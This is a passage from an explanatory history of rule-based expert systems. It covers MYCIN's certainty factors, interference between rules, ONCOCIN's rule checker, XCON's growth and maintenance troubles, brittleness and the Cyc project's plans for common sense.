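The memo proposed a test for every set of rules that could apply together. The expert would say what strength a single rule with all their conditions should have, and that answer would be compared with the formula's result. Ten rules about one conclusion can form 1,013 sets of two or more, and most experts would not answer that many questions.

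MYCIN's designers repaired one fault in the arithmetic. The original method added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, and one opposing rule of strength 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, just below the cut-off. Adding a single rule could therefore cancel the effect of all the others. From about 1977, the program combined numbers of opposite sign by dividing their sum by 1 minus the smaller absolute value. The same evidence now gave about 0.99. The change did not address dependent evidence, and on Clancey's summer day the new formula gives −0.88, which is further from his judgement than the old result.

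Even rewording a rule could alter the result. Suppose any one of three signs justifies a conclusion with strength 0.6. A single rule that joins the signs with OR never gives the conclusion a strength above 0.6, but three separate rules can raise it to 0.936, although the two versions are equivalent in ordinary logic. MYCIN's builders encouraged rule writers to use separate rules.

*Major Lessons from This Work* concedes that much of the overlap between MYCIN's rules was deliberate. A high fever and a high white-cell count both indicate how severe an infection is, so a system with rules for both can still cope when one result is missing. When both results are present, nothing stops the system from using the same information twice. The paper recommends looking for overlapping rules whenever someone enters a new one, and putting dependent signs together in a single rule. It also suggests giving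 general signs a small strength and specific ones an additional amount, and choosing strengths that allow for both complete and incomplete data. It calls this solution "not entirely satisfactory". Anyone who follows the advice also has to study the other rules before adding one, which the original design was meant to make unnecessary.

### How much did the exact numbers matter?

MYCIN prescribed well despite these flaws, and its designers had evidence that the exact strengths of its rules made little difference. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale and reran the ten meningitis cases from the evaluation by Yu and colleagues. With five intervals, for example, the only positive values left were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports how often the results changed.

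| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases with a different list of organisms, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment also changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Even when the only positive certainty factors were 0.5 and 1, seven of the ten patients would have received the same drugs. This is partly because a single antibiotic works against many organisms, and partly because MYCIN seldom needed the formula for combining certainty factors, since its chains of reasoning were short and often only one rule supported a given conclusion. Adams also thought that short chains and simple hypotheses had helped the method work in MYCIN, and warned that it might not do as well in other fields.

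The test is good evidence that an author did not have to choose carefully between 0.7 and 0.8, but much weaker evidence that an author could add a rule without looking at the rest, because Clancey and Cooper only changed the numbers on existing rules. And if most conclusions rest on one rule, such a test can reveal little double counting. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that the method depends on relatively few rules applying at any point. When many apply, small pieces of evidence eventually push every hypothesis towards 0.99, and the differences between the hypotheses disappear. A knowledge base that grows by gaining more rules about the same conclusions therefore loses some of the protection MYCIN got from having few rules apply at once.

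Heckerman and Horvitz preferred influence diagrams, in which arrows show what directly affects what. In Mr Holmes's case, arrows run from burglary and from earthquake to the alarm, and an expert estimates how likely the alarm is for each of the four combinations of those two events. If Mr Holmes then remembers that it is April Fools' Day and that his neighbour may be joking, the expert adds one arrow pointing to the phone call and revises only the estimates for the call. The expert still has to consider the rest of the diagram to decide where the arrows go, but then knows which estimates to revise. The method can require many estimates. An event with ten possible yes-or-no causes requires 1,024, unless the expert can use a shortcut. Shortliffe, who had devised certainty factors with Buchanan, came to favour belief networks, a closely related method. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*,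 which he wrote with Heckerman, describes them as a way to overcome many of the older model's limits.

### Interference between rules that are certain

Rules can also disturb each other when every fact is certain and no rule has a number attached. OPS4, R1's language, gave priority to the more specific of two matching rules, as in the houseplant system. Consider a mail-order firm with this rule:

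- Padding rule: IF a parcel is waiting AND its contents are fragile, THEN put it in a padded box and mark it ready.

The firm begins to sell abroad, where carriers want a signed declaration for breakable goods. A second employee adds a rule:

- Export rule: IF a parcel is waiting AND its contents are fragile AND the address is abroad, THEN attach a breakage declaration and mark it ready.

A glass vase for a customer in another country satisfies both rules. The export rule is more specific, so the engine applies it first. This changes the parcel's status from waiting to ready, so the padding rule no longer matches, and the vase ships with a declaration but no padding. Nobody has edited the padding rule, and it still works for domestic customers.

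Preferring specific rules lets a builder state a general policy once and add exceptions later without touching the original. But the engine cannot distinguish an exception, which should replace the general rule, from an extra step, which should accompany it. The second employee meant to add an extra step. Leaving out "mark it ready" would have avoided the problem, but only someone who knew about the padding rule would have seen the need. Ripple-down rules, a later method, attach each exception to the rule it corrects.

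Rules can also interact without competing, when one writes a fact into working memory that another reads. The firm has a rule that holds fragile parcels for Monday's van, which has racks. Another employee wants batteries packed in padded boxes and adds a rule that records any battery as fragile. The batteries get padded boxes, but they also stay in the warehouse until Monday. The two rules have only the word "fragile" in common, and the employee who added the second was thinking just about boxes.

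Bottaci built a small route-finding program to show how far such effects can reach. Each rule held the complete shortest route between two towns, so the rule for travelling from A to D listed the roads A–B, B–C and C–D. Adding a route was trivial and required no attention to the existing rules. But a new road between two towns may shorten a journey between two others, whose rule mentions neither end of the new road. Searching the rules for the names of the towns it connects would miss that journey, so the knowledge engineer has to ask the expert about the affected routes without knowing which they are. These rules contain no uncertainty, yet each depends on the whole road map. They are therefore a counterexample to Heckerman and Horvitz's view that rules without uncertainty are safe to add or change independently, although that view does hold for a rule about parallel lines.

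Bottaci's second version stored the roads that leave each town and the directions between towns, and worked out each journey one stage at a time. A new road now required only a local change. However, each rule could apply only when a shared item in working memory, called the context, had the right value, and each rule then reset the context for the next one. An author who set the wrong value could stop later rules from applying. A third version, which had no rules, was just as easy to extend. Bottaci concluded that the ease came from how the builder had organised the knowledge, and that writing it as rules did not provide that organisation.

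### What automatic checks could find

A program might catch interactions between rules that people could not foresee. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, describes one of the first such programs. It checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a system that advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in experimental treatment programmes. The checker took all the rules that set the same parameter in the same context, such as the dose of one drug in one drug combination. It listed every combination of the conditions in those rules, showed which rules applied to each, and marked four kinds of problem.

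| Possible problem | What the checker looked for | Why it might not be an error |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Two rules apply in the same situation and give different results | Always an error |
| Redundancy | Two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result | Harmless if the first successful rule settles the matter |
| Subsumption | Two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions | The author may want the narrower rule to add weight |
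| Missing rule | No rule applies to some combination of conditions | The combination may be impossible |

In one example, a program checked ONCOCIN's rules after a system builder had added one rule about the dose of the drug cytoxan and deleted another. The dose depended on whether the patient's blood counts called for a reduction, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation, which made eight combinations. The checker found one pair of redundant rules, one pair in conflict, and two combinations with no rule. Two other rules gave different doses for the same patient, but the checker correctly did not report a conflict, because one was a default that ONCOCIN would try only if the ordinary rules failed.

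While the team was building ONCOCIN, the checks turned up rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, and conflicts that usually arose because someone had assigned a rule to the wrong context. Specialists and knowledge engineers both found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules, since a table puts the rules that an author ought to compare side by side.

A person still had to decide which of the checker's warnings mattered. The checker could propose a rule for pregnant men or alcoholic infants, because nothing in the rules excluded them. Redundant rules caused no immediate trouble in ONCOCIN, but if someone later revised one and forgot the other, the system would contain a contradiction. In a system with certainty factors, redundant rules were a fault from the start, because they counted the same evidence twice.

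The method also suited ONCOCIN better than it would have suited MYCIN. ONCOCIN's facts were certain, so each patient fitted exactly one row of a table, whereas a patient in an EMYCIN system could partly fit several. The checker also could not detect that drooping leaves and limp stems have a common cause, because the two rules share no condition. *Major Lessons from This Work* says that an editing program can detect when two rules use the same concept, but physicians have to notice when two different concepts are causally related. Because the checker examined each group of rules separately, it would not have flagged the battery rule, which sets one fact and affects the vans through another.

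Later programs checked longer chains of rules. CHECK, which engineers wrote for Lockheed's expert-system software, also searched for rules that led back to themselves and conditions that no rule or user could satisfy. According to *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness*, it produced a chart of which rules depended on which others. The author of the battery rule could use such a chart to see where to look, but not to determine whether holding batteries until Monday was a mistake.

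The Stanford group concluded that checks of this kind gave useful hints but were not enough, and that the best test of a knowledge base was to run it on cases. Suwa and colleagues had already warned that even hundreds of test runs could rarely guarantee that a knowledge base was free of errors. When several experts contributed, the group found it best to put one person, whom they called a "czar", in charge of keeping the whole knowledge base consistent. MYCIN was perhaps small enough for one person to know well, but XCON grew far larger.

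## Why did XCON become hard to change?

In 1979 XCON, then called R1, was a prototype with about 250 rules. By 1987 it had 6,200, and Digital's staff changed about half of them every year. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that the program performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change.

| Date | Rules (approximate) | What had happened |
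|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott demonstrated a prototype that could configure simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Digital's experts had spent five months finding its mistakes |
| Mid-1980 | 500 | McDermott's group had rewritten it in a newer rule language |
| December 1980 | 850 | The program had gained several new abilities |
| 1983 | 2,400 | Digital's own staff had taken over and extended it to more computers |
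| 1987 | 6,200 | Digital was writing a replacement |

XCON's rule count is least certain for 1983. *R1 And Beyond*, the text of a talk given that year by Polit, a member of Digital's staff, puts it at 2,500. KubeDojo's online history, *The Rule-Based Fortune*, relies on a 1984 article by Judith Bachant and John McDermott and gives about 2,000 rules for 1982 and 3,300 for November 1983. XCON was growing so fast that it could have had all these totals within a year or so.

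Most of the early growth came from exceptions. After the demonstration, McDermott guessed the prototype had about half the knowledge it needed, but it turned out to have a third. Experts at Digital reviewed its output, and discussing one mistake usually brought up other situations the program could not handle. McDermott then wrote a rule to correct the mistake and several more for related cases. By September he had written twice as many rules for special situations as for the basic task.

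In the second half of 1980 the program grew because Digital had learned more about what it wanted. About 100 new rules corrected faults the factories had reported. Another 100 worked out a floor plan for the customer's machine room, so that the program could determine the cable lengths needed.

XCON added missing parts to incomplete orders, which was one of the main reasons for building it. McDermott was shocked when a factory manager told him that this made the program less useful. When a factory received an incomplete order, its staff assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest, so they needed a plan without the added parts. About 50 new rules made XCON configure such orders twice, the second time leaving out any component that depended on a missing one.

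The last 100 or so rules let customers who were buying many similar machines set their own requirements. These rules fired at the right point in a configuration, changed the facts in working memory to suit the customer, and let the ordinary rules continue. They were easy to add because the ordinary rules stayed almost the same. However, a person who studied only the ordinary rules could no longer tell what the program would do with one of these orders.

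### The rewrite of 1980

In April 1980, McDermott called refining and extending a system like R1 "quite easy". In 1981 he still reported that large additions went in with hardly any change to existing rules, but he warned that adding knowledge piece by piece was "likely to result in a knowledge base that is convoluted" and harder for its maintainers to understand. Both remarks describe adding rules without changing the old ones. An author who works this way may not notice that a new rule repeats an old one, or that a single general rule could replace it and four others.

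McDermott had learned this by rewriting the program. Charles Forgy, the main designer of R1's rule language, OPS4, had produced a new version, OPS5. A condition in OPS4 was a bare list of symbols, while OPS5 let authors refer to a component's properties by name. Translating the old rules one at a time would have taken a few weeks. McDermott and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon instead spent about four person-months redesigning the program, because it had a lot of redundancy and did some easy things in roundabout ways.

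They removed about 100 rules that checked whether a subtask had reached its goal. McDermott had first expected R1 to propose arrangements, test them and reject the bad ones. In practice, R1 had enough information at each step to choose the right component, so it never had to undo its work, and a subtask was over when none of its rules applied any more. Another 50 rules, which looked up further details about components, became unnecessary because OPS5 could keep a full description in working memory and match a rule against part of it.

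The group removed roughly 150 more rules by merging duplicates, finding generalisations and simplifying the program's strategies. It also added about 50, half to give the program new abilities and half to replace two pieces of ordinary LISP code. McDermott had used LISP for those two subtasks because the experts swore they had told him everything relevant, which turned out to be untrue.

The rewritten R1 had two-thirds as many rules as the old version but did more. McDermott concluded that people could make a knowledge base much easier to understand by rewriting it once they had collected most of the knowledge, and he expected that R1 would need more than one rewrite.

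Unlike later maintainers, McDermott's group had a small program to work on and included the person who had built it. Rewriting 6,200 rules at that group's pace would have taken about 33 person-months, even if the people doing it had known the rules as well as McDermott knew his. Meanwhile, other staff would have been changing about 60 rules a week to keep up with Digital's products.

### What one rule took for granted

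The 1981 article prints an English version of a rule called PUT-UB-MODULE-6. It concerns the Unibus, a shared connection through which many of a VAX's devices communicated with the processor. Circuit modules for the Unibus plug into slots in a frame called a backplane, several backplanes fit into a box, and the boxes go into cabinets. In slightly simpler words, the rule is:

IF
- the current subtask is to put Unibus modules into the backplanes of a box,
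- the program has chosen a module to try,
- that module is a multiplexer, which connects a group of terminals,
- the program has not yet given it any space on a cabinet panel,
- the program knows what type of backplane and how many slots it needs,
- a backplane of that type has enough free slots,
- the program knows the present Unibus load on that backplane, and
- the program knows where in the box that backplane is,

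THEN begin the subtask of checking the panel space for a multiplexer.

Each line is clear enough with a short glossary, but the rule interrupts one subtask to begin another and doesn't place the module itself. A reader has to find the second subtask's rules to learn what happens if the panel is full. Three of the conditions require only that the program has already worked something out, so the reader also has to know which earlier rules did that.

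When several rules applied, R1 relied heavily on specificity to choose among them, so these conditions could also give this rule priority over a general rule for placing modules. A maintainer might delete the condition about the backplane's position because it seems unnecessary. If the two rules then had equal priority, the program could place the multiplexer before checking that its panel would fit.

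McDermott's 1980 report describes the engineering behind the rule. A box holds five four-slot backplanes. A nine-slot backplane can usually replace two of these, but it can't replace the second and third, because one power regulator supplies the first two positions and another supplies the rest, and all the modules in a backplane have to draw on the same regulator. If a rule simply forbade a nine-slot backplane in that position, someone revising the rules for a redesigned box would need to find out that the restriction was about power.

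Some of XCON's subtasks depended on the results of others. XCON could not calculate the length of the Unibus until it had assigned boxes to cabinets and chosen the cables between backplanes. If the Unibus was too long, it needed a repeater, which went into a backplane of its own. If there was no panel space for a multiplexer, XCON had to choose between changing the preferred sequence of modules and moving all the remaining modules to other cabinets. If the customer's order included no other cabinet, XCON added one.

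Disk and tape drives created more dependencies between subtasks. They used a different bus, the Massbus, which had its own adaptors. Both kinds of adaptor took up space near the processor, and a machine with more than three adaptors in total needed an expansion cabinet. A change to the rules for disk drives could therefore change the number of cabinets, even if the drives went elsewhere.

### Why 280 small groups were not enough

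In 1983 McDermott found that XCON's rules fell into some 280 subtasks, with an average of about nine rules each. This grouping should have made XCON much easier to maintain. With 2,400 rules, there are nearly 2.9 million pairs that might interact. If rules interacted only within their own subtask, a maintainer would have about 10,000 pairs to consider, with only 36 in each group of nine.

The estimate depends on the groups being separate, and R1's were only partly so. In 1981 McDermott described them as "loosely coupled", which fairly described the work as the experts saw it, since they could readily name the stages and their order. But every subtask read and altered the same working memory. The panel check used facts that the rules for boxes and cabinets had left there, and the customer rules of 1980 were designed to change facts that other rules would use. A maintainer who read all nine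 rules in a group would still have had to know what the program had done before it reached them.

The grouping also recorded when a rule could apply, but not the rule's purpose. Of the 480 rules that McDermott extracted from the experts, 96 identified when a subtask should begin, and 384 extended a partly built configuration. R1 had about 750 rules before the rewrite, so more than a third must have come from elsewhere. According to KubeDojo, McDermott distinguished rules about configuration from more general rules for control and support. All these kinds of rules had the same IF-THEN form, and a single rule could include both engineering knowledge and an instruction about what to do next.

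In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) wrote that one of the major difficulties with large rule-based systems was that the functions and roles of the rules were usually not well specified, so people had trouble understanding and changing them. They called XCON's maintenance a "nightmare". That is a strong word from researchers who had not maintained XCON themselves and were arguing for their own rule language, but their diagnosis is consistent with what Digital did next.

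### The people who looked after it

Digital took several months to decide what a maintenance group should do, where it belonged in the company and who should run it. The group it set up in 1980 had a manager, Arnold Kraft, and eleven other people. Three collected data about components, five maintained and developed the program, and three worked on getting information to and from the factories and other departments.

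The five programmers had very different backgrounds, and one had done almost no programming. They took about three months on average to become proficient in OPS5, after which they could correct and extend the rules when faults appeared. In October, two of them extended the program to cover a second computer, the VAX-11/750. McDermott considered this a solid demonstration of skill because the two machines, though similar in many ways, differed in some important constraints.

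Polit remembered the handover as successful but difficult. Most of the maintainers were engineers with no expertise in artificial intelligence, and nobody in the group knew the rule language. They needed about a year and a great deal of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over the program, which had by then grown to about 1,000 rules. The two accounts are compatible, because a person can learn a language in three months and still need much longer to understand a program someone else wrote in it.

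The same difficulty returned with XSEL, a program that helped salespeople choose components and then passed the order to XCON. XCON's maintainers had no time to look after a second system, so Digital had to set up a formal programme to train other people to support existing systems, not to become researchers. Trainees took a fourteen-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship at a university or in one of the company's own AI groups. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital found that keeping one useful took specially trained staff as well as the original builders.

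The money was easy to justify while XCON performed well. According to Middlesex University's course notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95% to 98%, and people at the time estimated that it saved Digital $25 million a year. At that accuracy, between 1,600 and 4,000 of the orders would have contained errors. But before XCON, Digital had relied on technical editors who checked each order by hand and had become a bottleneck.

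Savings on that scale also help to explain why Digital kept adding to a program that its staff found hard to change. Another year's maintenance would have cost much less than going back to manual checks.

### RIME

Digital responded with a new rule language called RIME ("R1's implicit made explicit"). Its developers were partly laying the groundwork for a tool that would help people enter knowledge into XCON. They discovered that they did not understand XCON's task well enough to design such a tool, even though XCON performed the task every day.

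RIME was built around general problem-solving methods. Its best-known method, propose-and-apply, divided a subtask into fixed steps. Some rules proposed actions, others eliminated unsuitable ones, and the program then chose an action, carried it out and checked whether it had reached its goal. Every rule belonged to one of these steps, so a maintainer could tell what a rule was for from its step. In the older version, the maintainer often had to work this out from the rule's conditions and a knowledge of conflict resolution.

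Propose-and-apply could have prevented the problem at the mail-order firm from the discussion of interfering rules. The firm's export rule attached a breakage declaration to a vase and marked it ready, which prevented the padding rule from applying. Under propose-and-apply, one rule would propose padding and another would propose a declaration. The final check would detect that the padding was missing, and only that check would mark parcels ready, so the employee who added the export rule would have had no reason to include that step.

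RIME therefore gave the program an explicit place for checking goals. McDermott had good reason to remove these checks in 1980, since the program did not need them to run, but they may still be useful to the next maintainer, who has to know where one piece of work ends.

Yen and colleagues had a similar idea in their system, CLASP. A CLASP rule names the operation it performs, such as displaying the state of a car, and separate methods describe how to do it in different situations. The programmer who defines the operation states how the program should choose between methods. For car warnings, the programmer can ask for every method that applies, so the driver learns about both the low tyre and the low brake fluid. For another operation, the programmer can ask for only the most specific method. Nobody then has to guess whether a specific rule is an exception or an extra step. However, Yen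 and colleagues discussed these benefits using a simple example, and XCON's problems had appeared only when it was large.

The new languages also required more work from authors. They could no longer write down an expert's remark as a rule and rely on the engine to use it at the right time, because each rule had to have a place in a method. The extra work was probably worthwhile for a product range that had become too complex for one person to maintain. Digital also found ways to divide the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the range.

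Digital was still writing XCON's successor in RIME when Soloway and colleagues evaluated RIME's potential to make maintenance easier. A record of several years of product changes to the new version, including their unexpected side effects, would have been better evidence, but none could have existed in 1987. The evaluation also wasn't independent, because Bachant, one of the evaluators, had worked on RIME. It does show that people close to XCON thought its maintenance problems were serious enough to justify replacing a working program.

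According to the more dramatic account in the Middlesex notes, expensive rewriting was necessary to "restore the operation of the system", which suggests that the system had broken down. Soloway and colleagues, who were much closer to the events, describe a program that still did its job but took more and more effort to change.

XCON remained in use after work on its successor had begun. In 1989 members of Digital's expert-systems team looked back on a decade of work. Their paper, *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, treats XCON as part of a core of configuration systems. It is less clear how long the program remained in use after that. Compaq bought Digital in 1998.

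### Products, language or staff?

The growth of Digital's product range is the most obvious explanation for why XCON became hard to change. In 1979 the program needed information on 420 components for one computer. By November 1983, according to KubeDojo, it had 5,500 component descriptions and could configure every Digital system that sold in significant numbers. Many of the additions were for the PDP-11, an older family of computers with over ten times as many components as the VAX. The PDP-11's configuration constraints were also less specific, so XCON needed more rules to do the same kind of work.

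A new product did not always require a new rule. XCON kept its descriptions of components in a separate database, with an average of about eight properties for each. If a new disk drive behaved like an old one, someone could add it by entering its size, voltage and number of ports. The rules had to change when a product broke an existing pattern or when the factories wanted something different. The fast pace of new products created a lot of work, as it would have for any configurer, including AT&T's later PROSE, but it doesn't by itself explain why a change of the same size became harder to make.

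The rule language better explains why XCON became hard to change, because it did not require programmers to say what a rule was for. Individual rules were not hard to read. OPS5 made them considerably easier to read than OPS4 had, yet XCON grew hard to change in OPS5. Even in 1981, two of Digital's staff were writing an experimental version that represented the knowledge differently, so doubts about the format arose well before the program reached its full size. When Digital finally replaced OPS5, it chose a rule-based language with more structure. This agrees with Bottaci's conclusion that ease of extension depends on how the builder organises the knowledge.

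The main evidence that staff turnover made XCON hard to change is that its maintainers were hard to replace. Few people had the right training, and Polit describes groups within Digital competing to hire them. The most important change of staff was probably the first, when development moved from Carnegie Mellon to Digital. Almost all the development took place at Carnegie Mellon until the end of 1980, and Digital planned to do all of it from January 1981. As a result, most of the program's growth from 850 rules to 6,200 was the work of people who had not designed it. Neither Polit nor McDermott gives figures for how often maintainers left, so it is hard to say how much later departures mattered.

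Turnover would have done less harm if XCON's rules had recorded their purpose. When an experienced maintainer leaves, the company loses whatever that person knew that isn't in the rules, such as why a condition is there or which subtask has to come first. The shortage of experienced people was probably not the main problem, because by 1983 Digital was already giving new maintainers about a year of training and still decided that it needed a different language.

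## Could a reader of the rules foresee where the system would fail?

XCON's maintainers found it hard to predict how a change would affect the existing rules. But many of the program's mistakes came from rules that nobody had written, and nothing in the text of a knowledge base marks where a rule is missing.

Expert systems often failed suddenly on cases slightly outside those their builders had in mind, a fault called brittleness. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, wrote that brittle systems are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually don't detect when a case is beyond their limits. The second problem makes their failures hard to predict, because the program's answers look the same inside and outside those limits.

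### Cholera, amniotic fluid and a rusty car

McCarthy's main example was cholera. If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss long before that.

Every rule behind this advice may have been correct. MYCIN's rules led from facts about the patient to a choice of drugs, but the program never predicted what would happen to the patient next. McCarthy noted in a draft of the same lecture, *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1983), that the doctors who supplied the rules had thought about the effects of treatment, but MYCIN could not predict, for example, what would happen if a particular patient received penicillin. A reader who searched the rules for fluid loss might have noticed the gap, but only someone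 already thinking of cholera would have searched for it.

MYCIN's builders had meant it for blood infections and meningitis, and McCarthy expected any physician to realise that the diarrhoea needed treatment. But MYCIN accepted the case. When a user named a bacterium that was not on its list, such as the newly discovered cause of Legionnaires' disease, it returned "unrecognized response". The warning therefore depended on whether someone had added the organism to the list, not on whether the rules were adequate for the disease.

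McCarthy printed no transcript of the cholera consultation, but it was probably a real run. He had a guest account on MYCIN, and his working notes, *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), record a bug in the March 1983 version. MYCIN would accept amniotic fluid as a suspected site of infection even after the user had identified the patient as male. McCarthy thought this harmless, since the user would know better. But fixing it meant reading part of the program, changing several rules and adding another, whereas a person would only need to be told that nobody but a pregnant woman has amniotic fluid.

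The standard example of brittleness is a medical program that diagnoses measles when a user describes a rusty car. People usually tell the story without naming the program or citing a record of the session, so it is best treated as a thought experiment. It is a fair one, because the houseplant system has the same flaw. If a gardener describes a plastic fern that has faded to yellow, the engine will recommend plant food. None of the rules requires the plant to be alive, because their author was thinking only of living plants.

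### How a clear rule can hide a gap

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) called one cause of brittleness a "knowledge illusion". They imagined an expert entering a rule that if a doctor asks whether a patient has a symptom and the patient says yes, the patient has it. The rule looks sensible only because the reader already knows about doctors, patients and interviews. To the program, the terms are just labels, and the rule might as well be that if the result of F083(A,B,C) was D, then F002(B,C) is true.

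Someone reading the English version of the rule can easily supply the knowledge that a patient might lie about insanity in the family, without noticing that the program lacks it. Nobody would expect the coded version to allow for such a lie. The more natural a rule sounds, the harder it is to see what it leaves out, so readability can make the system's failures harder to predict.

People also leave out ordinary background in conversation. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, the closing part of his lecture, McCarthy gives the example of a customer who orders a bird cage. The customer doesn't have to mention that the bird can fly, and can refuse to pay if the builder leaves off the top. If the bird is a penguin and the customer doesn't want to pay for a top, the customer has to say so in advance. An expert who states a rule to a knowledge engineer relies on the same convention, but the program has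 none of the background the two people share.

### What R1's error reports measured

Tests of R1 measured how much its builder and Digital's experts had failed to foresee. In October and November 1979, Digital ran it on the 50 most recent orders, in batches of ten. Six experts spent eight hours checking the first order, two hours on the second and about an hour on each of the others. After each batch, McDermott and a Digital engineer corrected the faults and reran the failed orders.

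The experts found 12 mistakes, all but two of them in details finer than those that human configurers normally worked out. They were extremely impressed, and Digital concluded that R1 was ready for regular use. People there expected it would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly.

From May to December 1980, however, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders R1 processed. McDermott lists five causes, which were about equally common:

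- an incorrect description of a component;
- incorrect configuration knowledge;
- missing configuration knowledge;
- an error in the data someone had given to R1;
- confusion on the part of the person reporting the problem.

If each cause accounted for exactly a fifth of the reports, each affected about 8% of orders. The first three causes were faults in R1's own knowledge or data, so together they affected about 24% of orders, or about 16% excluding component descriptions. These are estimates, because McDermott says only that the causes were fairly evenly spread, and factory staff may have missed some mistakes.

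The trial had found 12 mistakes in 50 orders, which is also 24 per hundred. The match is partly luck, because the trial counted mistakes rather than orders, and by the middle of 1980 the average order was more complex and McDermott's group had rewritten the program. Even so, the figures show that correcting the trial's 12 mistakes had left many others. They do not show that R1 got worse after the trial, as the 40% might suggest.

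Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a program lacks rules for 300 unusual situations, and each occurs independently in one order out of a thousand. About 26% of orders will contain at least one. If the builders add rules for 12 of the situations, the share falls only to about 25%. McDermott similarly explained that R1's knowledge was still very incomplete because it had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

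The experts could not have warned McDermott that special situations would need twice as many rules as the basic task. He reported that estimating how much they knew was a foreign idea to them, and that their knowledge took two forms. When asked to describe the job, they gave a sparse but reliable picture of the whole. They also knew in great detail what could be added to a particular half-finished configuration. For example, the first and last slots of a backplane cannot hold a full-width board. An expert has little reason to mention this in an overview of the job, but would object at once to a diagram that showed such a board in the last slot. Experts recalled such details when they saw the program make a mistake.

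McDermott expected R1 always to make some mistakes, as human experts do, and he worried that Digital had not accepted this. He had persuaded people that R1 needed a long apprenticeship, but he suspected that many of its supporters still thought of it as an ordinary program that would have no bugs once it was finished.

### Narrow the task and keep correcting

One remedy was to choose a task on which mistakes would soon appear, and keep correcting them. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) recommended problems that come up routinely and take an expert an hour or two. Longer tasks probably required too much knowledge, and a problem that arose only once every six months would supply too few test cases. They turned down a proposed system for designing device controllers because every controller had different requirements. They also warned against tasks that depended mainly on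 common sense, which they called a "tar pit".

A team can find some gaps before writing any code. The builders of Pride, a Xerox system that helped engineers design the paper paths in copiers, first wrote down the experts' knowledge in a document of more than 20 pages, with over 100 pages of appendices. The experts corrected its errors and omissions, but here too reading was not enough. The knowledge engineers then tried to solve new design problems by following the document strictly, which exposed knowledge that the experts had been using without stating it.

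Correcting mistakes as they appeared eventually worked well for XCON. Bobrow and colleagues report that by 1986 it configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders, after more than 50 person-years of further work. Nearly half of the added rules refined its knowledge, while the rest covered new machines or extended the task. But Digital had a steady supply of similar orders, and factory staff who could spot a bad configuration. Waiting for mistakes to reveal gaps works much worse in a field where unusual cases are rare and a mistake can kill someone.

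This remedy also leaves the user to recognise cases outside the system's scope. McCarthy said that the physician using MYCIN was supposed to supply the common sense, and that it was "not clear" whether the program needed any of its own. An audience member thought that at least two of the program, the physician and the patient needed common sense for the patient to be safe.

### Supply general common sense

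Lenat and colleagues proposed to give programs the background knowledge that rule authors leave out. They argued that people fall back on more general knowledge, or on an analogy with a distant subject, when their specialised knowledge fails. A doctor who is stuck might think of the disease as an enemy and try to contain it. Cyc was meant to hold enough knowledge for a program to do the same.

In their example, the expert who enters the rule about symptoms also has to connect its terms to Cyc's existing concepts. Asking a question in an interview is a kind of querying, which is a kind of communication. Cyc already has general conditions for communication to succeed, such as that the listener can understand the message and the speaker wants to convey it, as well as a condition that people remember things accurately. Cyc would apply these conditions to the doctor and the patient, then reverse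 each one to get a possible exception, so the expert would not have to think of the exceptions. The patient may have misunderstood the question, may not want to answer truthfully, or may have misremembered.

Lenat and colleagues presented this mostly as what Cyc would do, not as the result of a trial. They accepted that no list of exceptions could be complete, since a deaf patient or a noisy room would add more, although the exceptions would become less likely as Cyc went into more detail. Every rule that involves asking a question relies on the same facts about communication, so adding a fact can improve all those rules and omitting one weakens them all. A person who reads only the medical rule can no longer tell when it will apply, because its exceptions depend on what Cyc contains about communication and memory.

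McCarthy agreed with Lenat's group that expert systems lacked common sense, but they disagreed about what it would take to supply it. Lenat and colleagues assumed that researchers had understood enough about representation and inference for years, and that "no one has sat down and done it". McCarthy said in 1983 that the obstacle was a need for new concepts, not the time needed to enter data. In his cholera example, a program has to reason about a drug killing bacteria while the patient loses fluid, and he considered finding a convenient way to express such simultaneous events a major unsolved problem.

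### What the argument for Cyc predicted

Lenat and colleagues planned to start with about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, each of a different type. They would encode both what each article stated and what its writer assumed readers knew. They illustrated such assumptions with two sentences that McCarthy had suggested: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader has to infer that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. That inference depends on knowing that people react only to events they have learned about, and that news of famous people travels.

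Between 10 and 50 lightly trained workers would then add the other 30,000 or so articles, mostly by copying the entry for a similar subject and editing it. An entry for Britannia metal, for instance, could start as a copy of the one for pewter. Lenat and colleagues estimated that the work would take about 150 person-years at one paragraph per person per day. They also said how they would measure progress and what they would do if the project fell short.

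| Prediction | Measure | Response to failure |
|---|---|---|
| The first 400 articles will cover every type of knowledge needed | About 10,000 entries, roughly half of them very general | Rethink the whole project |
| The need for new common-sense entries will level off | A fall from dozens per article in 1985 to about 0.1, after a few thousand articles | Give all workers tools for adding common sense, and perhaps reorganise it |
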